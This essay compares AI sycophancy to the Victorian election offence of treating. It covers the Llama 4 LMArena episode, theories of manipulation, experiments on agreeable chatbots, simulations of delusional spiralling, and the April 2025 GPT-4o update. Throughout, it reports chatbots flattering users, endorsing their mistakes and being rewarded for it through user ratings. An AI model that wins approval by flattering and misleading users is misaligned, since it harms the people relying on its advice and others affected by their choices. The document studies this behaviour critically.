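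On public leaderboards people actually vote. A visitor to LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena, types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena turns these votes into ratings with the same Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for reward models, on a scale where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose that one version of a model is more flattering than another but no more accurate, and wins 55% of the votes between them. Its rating will be higher by

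$$400\times\log_{10}\frac{0.55}{0.45}\approx 35 \text{ points}$$

Near the top of the leaderboard, that can be worth several places.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and announced that an experimental chat version had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that this version was optimised for conversation, and it was not the one people could download. Users noticed that it wrote long, chatty answers with a lot of emoji. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and changed its rules. When LMArena added the version Meta had released, it ranked 32nd.

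This resembles the Hexham suppers in several ways. Nobody paid the voters or asked them to promise anything, they presumably liked what they got, and Meta gained a headline. The votes also mattered to people who had not cast them, because developers and buyers use the leaderboard to compare models.

But part of the complaint against Meta was that it had advertised one model with another model's score, which would have been misleading even if the experimental version had been curt. Chattiness also isn't the same as sycophancy. The drop from second to 32nd reflects every difference between the two versions, so we can't tell from the ranking alone how much of it was due to unearned agreement. Better evidence that unearned agreement wins votes on the site is the lean that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found there when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. LMArena can adjust its ratings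 for length and formatting, but this won't catch a short, plain answer that agrees with a visitor's mistaken view.

The comparison is also strong for users who owe duties to somebody else. A doctor who checks a diagnosis with an assistant, or a judge who uses one to test a draft ruling, is not free to choose on a whim. If the assistant agrees too readily with the doctor's first guess, the patient suffers. For a similar reason, many hospitals restrict the free lunches that drug companies offer doctors.

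Still, a drug company wants to influence the prescription and a candidate wants to influence the vote, whereas the provider of a general assistant usually doesn't care which diagnosis the doctor reaches, only that the doctor keeps using the product. The harm to the patient is a side effect of winning the doctor's business.

### Bribery, undue influence and their neighbours

An assistant's flattery might resemble bribery as well as treating. A bribe of £5 gives the voter a bad but intelligible reason to vote one way rather than another. A provider that offered a free month in return for a five-star review would be close to bribery. Praise doesn't work like that, because the user doesn't weigh it as payment.

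Undue influence, the third of the classic election offences, is further away. Since November 2023 the main definition has been section 114A of the *Representation of the People Act 1983*, which the Elections Act 2022 inserted. It covers people who try to control or obstruct someone's vote by any of the following means:

- violence, or damage to property or reputation;
- financial loss;
- spiritual injury or undue spiritual pressure;
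- other acts of intimidation;
- deception about how the election is run.

The older wording, which section 115 keeps for local elections in Scotland and Wales, includes any "fraudulent device or contrivance". The Law Commission's paper gives the example of a leaflet made to look like a rival party's. Under the new section, deception counts only if it concerns the administration of the election, such as a lie about the date of the poll, and nothing on the list resembles pleasing someone.

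A closer match is the private law of undue influence, which the election judges drew on when priests told people how to vote. Under that law, a will or contract can fail because one person abused another's trust. The wrong lies in the relationship and doesn't require a threat. If a lonely user came to rely on a companion chatbot and then bought whatever it recommended, undue influence in this sense would describe the problem better than section 114A does.

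| Wrong | Is a bargain needed? | Is the thing given real? | Does it work through judgement or round it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating | No | Yes: food, drink or entertainment | Mostly round it, by way of gratitude and liking |
| Bribery | Not for a payment before the poll; courts wanted evidence of one for a payment afterwards | Yes: money, a job, or the promise of them | Through it, by adding an improper reason |
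| Undue influence (section 114A) | No | Usually nothing is given; the means are harm, threats, pressure or deceit | Through it when people give in to a threat; round it when they are deceived |
| Flattery | No | The pleasure is real, but the praise may be unearned | Usually round it, though praise can look like evidence |
| Manipulation | No | There may be no gift at all | Round it, or through it by way of a mistake, depending on the theory |
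| Institutional corruption | No | Often, as with lawful campaign donations | It can do either, since the test is whether the institution loses sight of its purpose |

Unlike the other entries in the table, flattery is often innocent. People flatter to be kind, and a compliment becomes comparable to treating only when someone uses it to win a choice that should depend on something else.

### Accounts of manipulation

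Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the main theories differ on whether a flattering assistant manipulates its user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation begins with ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya, the first of which is to charm her into wanting to please him.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as deliberately hidden influence, which steers people in ways they are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Users can see an assistant's compliment but not the ratings that made it likely or the A/B test that kept it. Whether the influence is hidden depends on whether the compliment or the process behind it matters more. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though they are obvious.

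Treating can also be done openly, as it was at Rochester, where everyone could see the ale. If a provider told its users that it had trained the assistant to be agreeable, the influence would no longer be hidden, but the assistant could still win ratings by being agreeable. Openness helped the candidate in the St George's case, but only as evidence of an innocent purpose.

Robert Noggle proposed a different theory in 1996, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something less relevant, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Praise for the biscuit plan could cause all three faults by leading the user to believe that the plan is sound, think about the packaging instead of the postage, and feel more confident than the figures justify.

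Charm causes trouble for this theory, because a charmed person needn't have any faulty belief or emotion. The publisher's summary of Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) nevertheless lists charm offensives, along with flattery, as ordinary manipulation. His newer theory is that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which may be a faulty state of mind or a choice that goes against the person's own better judgement. (Noggle also wrote the encyclopedia entry, which reports objections to his own view.)

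Under Noggle's theory, if a user enjoys a compliment without believing it, thinks it would be better to stop, and goes back anyway, the assistant has induced a mistake. If the user simply likes compliments, there is no mistake and so no manipulation. The thumbs-up would still distort the ratings, though, which the comparison with treating covers and Noggle's theory does not.

Michael Klenk's account fits the way providers develop assistants better than either of these. Klenk holds that manipulators are negligent. They influence people without caring whether their method shows those people any reasons. A provider that keeps whichever version brings users back, and never checks why they come back, matches this description almost exactly. Corrupt treating requires more, since on Mawrey's definition the host must know that the treating is wrong. A careless provider could therefore manipulate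 its users, in Klenk's sense, without treating them corruptly. (Whether a model can have a purpose of its own is a separate question.)

Some philosophers doubt that manipulation is usually wrong. Shlomo Cohen counts it as manipulation to soothe people's insecurities so that a conversation goes smoothly, and argues that human relations depend on such behavior. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship. Her idea seems the most useful for AI assistants because it explains why the same praise is polite from a dinner guest but a failure of duty from an accountant. It also means that whether an assistant's manipulation is wrong depends partly on what the provider has told users to expect. A company that sells its assistant as an expert adviser has set stricter terms than one that sells a cartoon companion.

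### Corruption without a corrupt person

The offence of treating and most theories of manipulation focus on a wrongdoer, but theories of institutional corruption were designed for cases where there may not be one. The political theorist Dennis Thompson developed the idea in a 1995 book about the US Congress and, as Lessig explains in *Institutional Corruptions* (2013), defined it by contrast with individual corruption. In individual corruption, an official does someone a favour for private gain. In institutional corruption, the gain helps the official or the institution do its proper work, as campaign money does, but it comes in conditions that tend to undermine the institution's procedures. In *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, Thompson argues that developed democracies may have reduced individual corruption but are prone to institutional corruption, which may be more insidious.

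Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, gives a broader definition in *Institutional Corruption Defined*. He describes a "systemic and strategic influence" that may be legal, and even ethical by current standards, but makes an institution less effective by diverting it from its purpose. He compares it to a magnet that pulls a compass needle away from north without breaking it or stopping it from moving freely.

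Developers use user ratings for guidance, and flattery can distort those ratings without anyone at the provider intending it. An engineer adds a signal from users' clicks, a manager picks the version that did better in a test, and each may have acted reasonably.

Lessig's best-known example, Congress, fits less well. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, he uses the term "dependence corruption" for the way elected officials come to govern for their donors without any explicit exchange of favours. Congress depends on donors when its members ought to answer to voters. A provider that depends on its users depends on the people it ought to serve, and goes wrong only if it uses their momentary approval to measure whether it has served them well.

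The theory also applies only to an institution with an agreed purpose. LMArena's is to show which models give better answers, so a model that wins votes there by flattery diverts it from that purpose, in Lessig's sense. A company that sells chatbots can reply that its purpose is to give customers what they want, and that returning customers prove it has succeeded. That reply is weaker when the company has advertised reliable advice.

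Institutional corruption requires no guilty party, so the concept suits products shaped by hundreds of people and a long series of automated tests. For the same reason, the concept cannot be used to distinguish a provider that drifted into flattery from one that measured how much flattery earned and decided to keep it.

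## Whether being pleased changes what users judge and do

An assistant's praise is an inducement only if it changes how people judge or act, so the comparison with treating at elections needs evidence that pleasing users can sway them. In most of the experiments so far, people discuss a personal problem with a chatbot that researchers have told to take the user's side. The researchers then measure effects on two choices, what to do about the problem and whether to use the chatbot again. The evidence for an effect on the second choice is stronger.

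### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran the best-known experiments, published as *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They first compared 11 models with human advisers. Among replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what a user had done or planned, they counted the share that endorsed it. On ordinary requests for advice, the human share was 39%, and the models' share was on average 48% higher (apparently in percentage points). For the typical model, only 885 of about 3,000 replies to these requests took a clear side. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that they had. The models took the poster's side in 51%.

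Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. The researchers also varied the reply's tone in the first experiment, and in the second they told some participants that a person had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's conduct either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

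The table shows the difference the agreeable reply made, in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Repair means apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | People | Sense of being in the right | Willingness to repair | Wish to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying tone | 804 | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) |
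| Imagined dispute, varying stated author | 801 | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

Participants also rated the agreeable replies as 9 to 15% better and trusted their source more. Neither a friendlier tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply changed how far it swayed them, although they trusted the supposed human more than the AI.

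These are mostly statements of intention, but there is a little evidence about behaviour. Participants in the imagined disputes wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one. (The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, lacked the second experiment and so had 1,604 participants. It put the models' overall excess of approval at 50%, where the published article has 49%.)

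The main weakness is that the comparison chatbot told users they had behaved badly. The differences in the table therefore combine the effects of approval and blame, and nobody can tell from them how large each effect is. Separating the two would require a neutral condition, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge they did not have. They explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. But if neutral replies work like approval, much of the effect may come from the blame.

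### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. Their neutral chatbot was GPT-4o with a second step that removed any validating language from its replies.

The longest study assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. They discussed questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do some harm. At the end, users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The agreeable chatbot's users had also become nearly as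 inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

Users of the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied by 0.20 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If you picked one person at random from each group, the user of the agreeable chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

A shorter study suggests how this might happen. After one conversation with the agreeable chatbot, people expected that it would take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (*d* = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (*d* = 0.26).

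Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the agreeable one spent as much time with other people, felt about as well understood by them, and were no less humble about their own opinions. Three of the four main outcomes in the three-week study showed no reliable effect, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome.

The results on self-regard are also mixed. In three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that brief conversations about politics with sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, and made them more inclined to think themselves better than average. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant rise, after three weeks of personal advice, in how people rated themselves against the average person.

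They also ran an experiment on interpersonal conflicts with 1,099 people. Compared with the neutral chatbot, a single conversation with the agreeable one did not make people blame the other person more or make them worse at seeing that person's side. These questions differ from the ones about being in the right and making amends, so the findings don't contradict the results in *Science*. But they suggest that one flattering chat about a quarrel has less effect than you would expect from the table when the comparison is with a neutral chatbot rather than a hostile one.

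### Which chatbot people choose

Of these experiments, Ibrahim and colleagues' last study is the most like an election. Five hundred people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without labels and in random order, and then chose the one they would most like to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

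So the agreeable chatbot won votes by being pleasant, although the voters had come for advice.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied everyday tasks instead of personal troubles. They wrote instructions that made OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini strict, mildly flattering or extremely flattering, and left a fourth version unchanged. In an automated test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The strict version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the unchanged version 60%, the mildly flattering version 45% and the extremely flattering version 9%.

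Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, each with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the strict version lower than the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one. On these figures, a provider would lose approval by making its assistant stricter and gain none by making it more flattering.

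The gap in approval may not show that users dislike accuracy. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its readiness to disagree, and users may have disliked the tone. Users also never saw the assistant pass the accuracy test, which was run separately. The stricter assistant might have won more approval if it had been as warm as the other one.

### Whether users notice

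Users can only discount flattery that they recognise. In the second experiment in *Science*, the agreeable reply had more effect on participants who thought its author was objective, which suggests that this matters in practice.

Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants called both chatbots objective at the same rate, which suggests they could not tell when one was flattering them. If so, they mistook agreement for an outside opinion, which is much of what people want when they ask for advice.

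However, the preprint's evidence is thin. The researchers used GPT-4o to search participants' written comments for remarks about fairness or objectivity. It found them in 7% of comments on the agreeable chatbot and 8% of comments on the disapproving one. Other participants may have thought a chatbot was biased without writing it down. Neither chatbot was balanced, so the figures also don't show that people confuse flattery with balanced advice.

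People might still miss that a model was siding with them, because the models seldom told users outright that they were right. When one user admitted to deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, the model attributed the pretence to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

Other evidence suggests that people notice flattery when they have something to compare it with. In the choice between three chatbots, people who picked the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The Reddit users whom Noshin and colleagues studied made such comparisons themselves. Some put the same question to Claude or Gemini, some reworded it and looked for contradictions, and one pretended to be somebody else. They were already discussing the problem online, so they are probably better at spotting it than most people.

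Some people discount flattery when they notice it. Noshin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which sycophancy combined with a very friendly manner reduced trust, because users found it inauthentic. But others notice flattery and don't mind it, such as a participant in an earlier study who described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

Dan Jurafsky, senior author on the *Science* article, thinks users know that chatbots flatter them but don't know how the flattery affects them. If he is right, the usual test of whether someone has been fooled, which is whether they recognized the flattery, gives the wrong answer here.

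### Tasks with a right answer

Approval and intentions are easier to measure than performance, and the results on performance are less alarming. Discussions with each of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini changed people's opinions in 36 to 39% of cases. The strict version left people less confident in 14% of discussions, compared with 4% for the ordinary version, though the overall test for differences in loss of confidence was not quite significant.

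In a second study, 198 people wrote two complaint emails and revised them using the assistant's comments. Their marks rose by 0.24 to 0.34 on a five-point scale, and the final marks did not differ significantly between versions of the assistant. The confidence intervals allow for a difference of at most about a fifth of a point from the ordinary version. But an email about noisy neighbours is easy to write, and flattery may do more damage on tasks where people depend more on criticism. Another limitation is that an AI model marked the emails.

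*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports a larger effect, using a number puzzle. The study showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants gave a guess, received another example from a chatbot, and guessed again. Someone who thinks the numbers go up in twos learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, but 2, 8, 14 shows that the guess is wrong.

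| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from a prepared list | 29.5% |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction on examples, but told to praise the user | 11.8% |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, with no special instruction | 5.9% |

People did about as badly with GPT-5.1, which had no instruction to flatter, as with a chatbot told to confirm every guess, and both raised their confidence by a similar amount. Compliments seem to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since people did no worse with the chatbot that praised them than with the ordinary one. The comparison between random and ordinary examples was exploratory, and more people dropped out of the random condition before giving a final rating. Still, this experiment measured what people managed to do, which most of the others did not.

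Batista and Griffiths explain the result as a sampling error. The chatbot picks examples because they fit the user's guess, and the user treats them as independent evidence for it. Under their assumptions, even users who are neither vain nor careless grow surer of whichever hypothesis they started with, though the average user is exactly as likely to hold each hypothesis as before.

### A rational user who is misled

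Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, applied similar reasoning to a more serious problem. "Delusional spiralling" is a name for what happens when long conversations with a chatbot leave someone dangerously confident of something outlandish. The researchers, most of them at MIT, simulated a user who reasons correctly from what the chatbot reports. The question has two possible answers, for example whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the user starts out undecided. Suppose that they are safe. Each round has four steps:

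1. The user voices one of the two opinions, with a probability equal to her current belief in it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. In an honest round it picks one at random and reports it accurately. In a sycophantic round it reports whatever best supports the opinion that the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent it.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that every round is honest.

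Each report multiplies the user's odds on the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. She has to hear twelve more reports for the false answer than against it to become 99% sure of it, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

Each rate of sycophancy was tested in 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds. With an honest chatbot, the user almost never spiralled. She spiralled significantly more often when one round in ten was sycophantic, and the risk rose with the rate, reaching one in two when every round was. In that case the truth has no influence on the chatbot's replies, and she ends up believing whichever answer she happened to favour early on. A chatbot that made random claims misled her less often at every rate, so echoing her opinions did harm beyond that of the falsehoods themselves.

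Making the chatbot truthful reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, and the model's settings allow a short calculation that shows why. Suppose that every round is sycophantic but the chatbot may only report real evidence. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support her whenever at least one of the two pieces points that way, which happens 64% of the time. If she says they are safe, it reports evidence of danger only when it has nothing else, 16% of the time. So if her belief in the false answer is $p$, the chance that the next report supports it is

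$$0.64p+0.16(1-p)=0.16+0.48p$$

An honest chatbot would support the false answer 40% of the time, whatever the user believed. The sycophantic one also supports it 40% of the time while she is undecided, at $p=0.5$. But once $p$, her confidence in the false answer, passes about 0.71, she is more likely to hear evidence for that answer than against it. Three misleading reports at the start of a conversation are enough to raise $p$ above that level, and all three can be true. The assistant that never mentions the postage on the dog biscuits also misleads without saying anything false.

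The model is a simplification. Its user consults nobody else for 100 rounds, and real questions seldom have only two answers. It shows that people can go wrong in this way without being foolish, but we can't use it to estimate how often flattery caused the real cases.

### Why warnings do little

Chandra and colleagues then simulated a user who had been warned how the chatbot worked but had to estimate, as the conversation went on, how often it was sycophantic. The warning made spirals much rarer, but they were still more common than with an honest chatbot when between 10 and 50% of rounds were sycophantic.

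At higher rates of sycophancy, the forewarned user quickly noticed that the chatbot echoed her, so she stopped listening and remained undecided. At moderate rates, it was informative often enough to be worth hearing, and she couldn't tell which reports it had chosen to please her. A truthful sycophant was harder to detect than one that made things up, and therefore more dangerous to her.

The remaining risk must be small, however, because a user who reasons correctly and understands the chatbot's strategy can't be badly wrong very often. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false answer to 1 in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she initially thought possible. The large effects in the paper come from a user who is called "ideal" even though she wrongly takes the chatbot to be honest. The researchers reply that even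 a slight increase in risk is dangerous when a technology has a billion users.

Real people may do worse than the simulated one. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, two men whose delusions *The New York Times* described, kept getting worse even after they came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested warnings on 2,610 people. Each person talked about a real conflict with the same kind of agreeable chatbot used in the *Science* experiment, and saw one of three banners or none. The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI, and had no detectable effect. The second warned that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. Both warnings made people trust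 the chatbot less and think it less objective, but neither reliably changed how strongly they felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends.

The paper's title is more definite than its results justify. The two stronger warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and the sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, which was not. These effects are too similar to show that the warnings change perceived objectivity but not the sense of being in the right. The researchers had decided beforehand to call a warning ineffective only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. For the sense of being in the right, the data do not rule out benefits of up to about 0.20 from the stronger warnings. The warning banners probably help a little at best.

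The stronger warnings reduced people's wish to use the chatbot again by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. A provider that told its users about the flattery might therefore gain fewer return visits from it, even if those users still thought they had been right.

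## Purpose: for whose sake the assistant pleases

Kind praise and calculated praise can sway a user equally well, so proving that praise works doesn't show whether it is corrupt. The *purpose test* is whether the user's need or the provider's potential gain better explains the assistant's accommodation. Usually both play some part, a difficulty Victorian election judges also faced with candidates who were generous to the poor.

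### Coal, beef and blankets

The judges developed their views on mixed motives mostly in charity cases, which they decided mainly under the bribery provisions. Their reasoning is still useful for understanding treating, because both offences depended on the giver's motive.

Long before the Windsor election of 1874, a flood caused distress in the area, and a landowner who later stood for the seat gave his tenants, some of whom had votes, about £100 worth of coal, beef and tea. When counsel asked whether he had the election in mind at the time, he hesitated to deny it altogether. Baron Bramwell was certain that the landowner had thought of the election, but found nothing corrupt. In his view, a man with a legitimate motive for a gift need not withhold it because he also has an illegitimate one. Some judges approved of this, but others thought it too wide and likely to mislead candidates. Somebody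 is always in need, so a candidate can nearly always find a legitimate motive.

In the December before the general election of 1880, Thomas Parry, who regularly gave to charity around Boston in Lincolnshire, had his agent distribute 150 tons of coal to the poor. People collected it with printed cards that had "With Mr. Parry's compliments" on the back. Mr Justice Grove doubted that a court could rely on the pure motive and ignore the corrupt one. He called the matter "a question of degree", with a limit somewhere that nobody could put into words. Parry lost his seat because his agent had meant to influence votes. But Grove did not report Parry as personally guilty, because he thought Parry had not expected an election so soon.

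In a later case at Salisbury, the winning candidate gave £100 for coal and blankets just after the poll. He had made a similar gift in 1880, when he lost, and by local tradition each member gave £100 a year. The court accepted that the gift was honest charity. Baron Pollock was not sure he would have gone as far as Bramwell. He preferred to look at all the evidence and ask what was "the governing principle in the mind of the man" who gave.

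### Three rival tests

These judgments suggest three different questions:

- Would the giver have done the same without the corrupt motive? (Windsor)
- How much did each motive weigh? (Boston)
- Which motive governed? (Salisbury)

Bramwell observed that the same gifts would have been lawful from a man who had no plans to stand for election. The Windsor question is stricter: whether this man would have made the gifts anyway. That is harder to show, but it is the more useful question because the easier standard would excuse any candidate whose gifts went to a poor family.

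A court could answer the Salisbury question by looking at what the giver did when charity and ambition would have led to different choices. Sending coal to a voter's house instead of the coldest house, for example, would suggest ambition. Pollock didn't propose this test, but it would let a court apply his "governing principle" to conduct it can observe.

The tests can disagree. Suppose that a man gives away coal only if his reasons add up to at least 10 on some scale.

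| Strength of charity | Strength of ambition | Would he have given anyway? | Which motive weighed more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | No | Charity (64%) |
| 10 | 15 | Yes | Ambition (60%) |

The man in the top row is mostly charitable, but he would not have given the poor any coal without an election. The man in the bottom row is mostly ambitious, but he would have given the coal anyway. The table doesn't show which motive governed, because that depends on where each man sent the coal.

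People may also misjudge their own motives. In a treating case at Wigan, Mr Justice Bowen suspected that those who relieve the poor at election time are often moved by party feeling "wearing the dress of charity", perhaps without knowing it. A team that keeps the friendlier version of a chatbot because users seem happier with it could make the same mistake.

### Whose purpose it is

An assistant's "purpose" is harder to identify than a candidate's, which is at least in the candidate's mind. It could mean the aim the provider states, the objective the provider trains the model on, or a goal the model itself has come to represent.

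A company's stated aims are the easiest evidence to find but the weakest, because a company can state an aim without acting on it. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made ChatGPT excessively sycophantic even though the Spec prohibited sycophancy. Internal memos and decisions are better evidence of what a company wants, though outsiders seldom see them.

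The training objective is closer to an instruction that the provider really gave. It usually combines several reward signals with different weights, which makes it sound ideal for Grove's question of degree. But the weights can mislead. Suppose that a developer's main reward favours a frank answer about the dog biscuit plan by 0.10, while a reward based on user ratings favours the flattering answer by 0.40. If the ratings get 30% of the weight and the main reward 70%, the flattering answer comes out ahead by

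$$0.30\times0.40-0.70\times0.10=0.05$$

If a model flatters half the time before training, and the penalty strength β is 0.1 as in the earlier example of preference training, this small lead raises its rate of flattery to about 62%. With the main reward alone, training would have cut the rate to about 27%. The ratings therefore decide the outcome even though they have less than a third of the weight. They also push harder than the main reward on this particular answer, by 0.12 against 0.07, so which reward counts for more depends on whether one compares their assigned weights or their effects on this answer. The reliable way to find out what a signal does is to train the model again without it.

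The provider's purpose matters most to the comparison with treating, because the provider receives the ratings and subscriptions. A goal inside the model would matter much as the intention of Parry's agent did. It could make the provider answerable for the result without showing that anyone at the company intended it.

### Searching for a goal inside the model

A language model handles text as long lists of numbers called activations. To look for a character trait in them, researchers can describe the trait in ordinary words, have the model answer questions under instructions to display it and then under instructions to avoid it, and subtract one average from the other:

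$$v=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation in each case, and $v$ is a *persona vector*, a direction that corresponds to the trait. The further the activations for a new answer lie in that direction, the more strongly the model presumably displays the trait. Adding a multiple of $v$ while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one suppresses it. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can also use the vectors to flag training examples likely to change a model's character, including some that ordinary content filters miss.

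Whether this can reveal an assistant's motives depends on the description that the researchers start with. *Steering at the Source* (2026) describes the sycophantic persona as a model that "prioritizes user satisfaction by emphasizing praise and agreement". That definition covers what the model does but not what anyone gains by it, so a vector built from it should respond to both a sincere enthusiast and a salesman.

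Suppressing flattery also does not reveal what caused it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf persona vectors rival steering designed to reduce sycophancy. If vectors made for other purposes can reduce flattery about as well, then a vector that works is not necessarily the reason the model flatters.

In a more relevant experiment, researchers could instruct a model to be warm in order to win a high rating, then to be equally warm in order to comfort the user, and subtract the average internal activations in the second case from those in the first. If the resulting direction was also active when the model flattered people without any such instruction, and suppressing it removed the unearned praise but left the warmth, that would be fair evidence that the model pleases people for the sake of ratings. If the direction was active only when someone mentioned ratings, it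 might just represent the topic of ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of an assistant that pleased users too much is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and journalists later interviewed the people involved.

In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had aimed to make the default personality "feel more intuitive and effective". It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead.

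The later account, dated 2 May, is more detailed. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested individually. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", but it called this an early assessment and gave no figures for each change's contribution.

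OpenAI's routine evaluations before the launch generally looked good, like the A/B test, but none of them tracked sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers, who chat with each new model to get a feel for it, said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of that impression alone, and launched it because of the positive signals from users.

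Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, report that by April 2025 the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 the company had hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot, a decision that was controversial among colleagues.

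Engineers had built many versions of the update and narrowed them down to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH praised users extravagantly and tried too hard to keep conversations going, but the company released it anyway. In its own accounts, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, but doesn't give return visits as a reason for the launch.

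The public reacted quickly. One user mockingly asked about a café that would serve soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the idea "has potential". OpenAI found more serious problems than flattery, as the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

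### Where the tests disagree about it

GPT-4o would probably have flattered people less without the reward from users' clicks. OpenAI's explanation implies this, although the company has not published a version of the model trained without that reward. The Windsor question therefore counts against the training, but it is harder to apply to the release. Even if OpenAI had not cared about return visits, it would have known that users preferred HH's answers, and a company that only wanted to serve users might have launched HH for that reason.

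Weighing the motives, as Grove did, leads to a milder judgment. The engineers wanted the update to be better at science and coding as well as more intuitive, and every version that reached the A/B test had scored well on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then chose among those versions by popularity. Popularity was a small part of what OpenAI wanted from the update as a whole, but it may have been nearly the only reason it chose HH over the others.

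We need to look at moments when the aims conflicted to find the governing motive. At the launch, OpenAI gave more weight to users' approval and return visits than to the testers' judgement. Three days later, it withdrew a version that had brought people back more often in its own test. This counts only slightly in its favour, because public ridicule of a chatbot is also bad for business.

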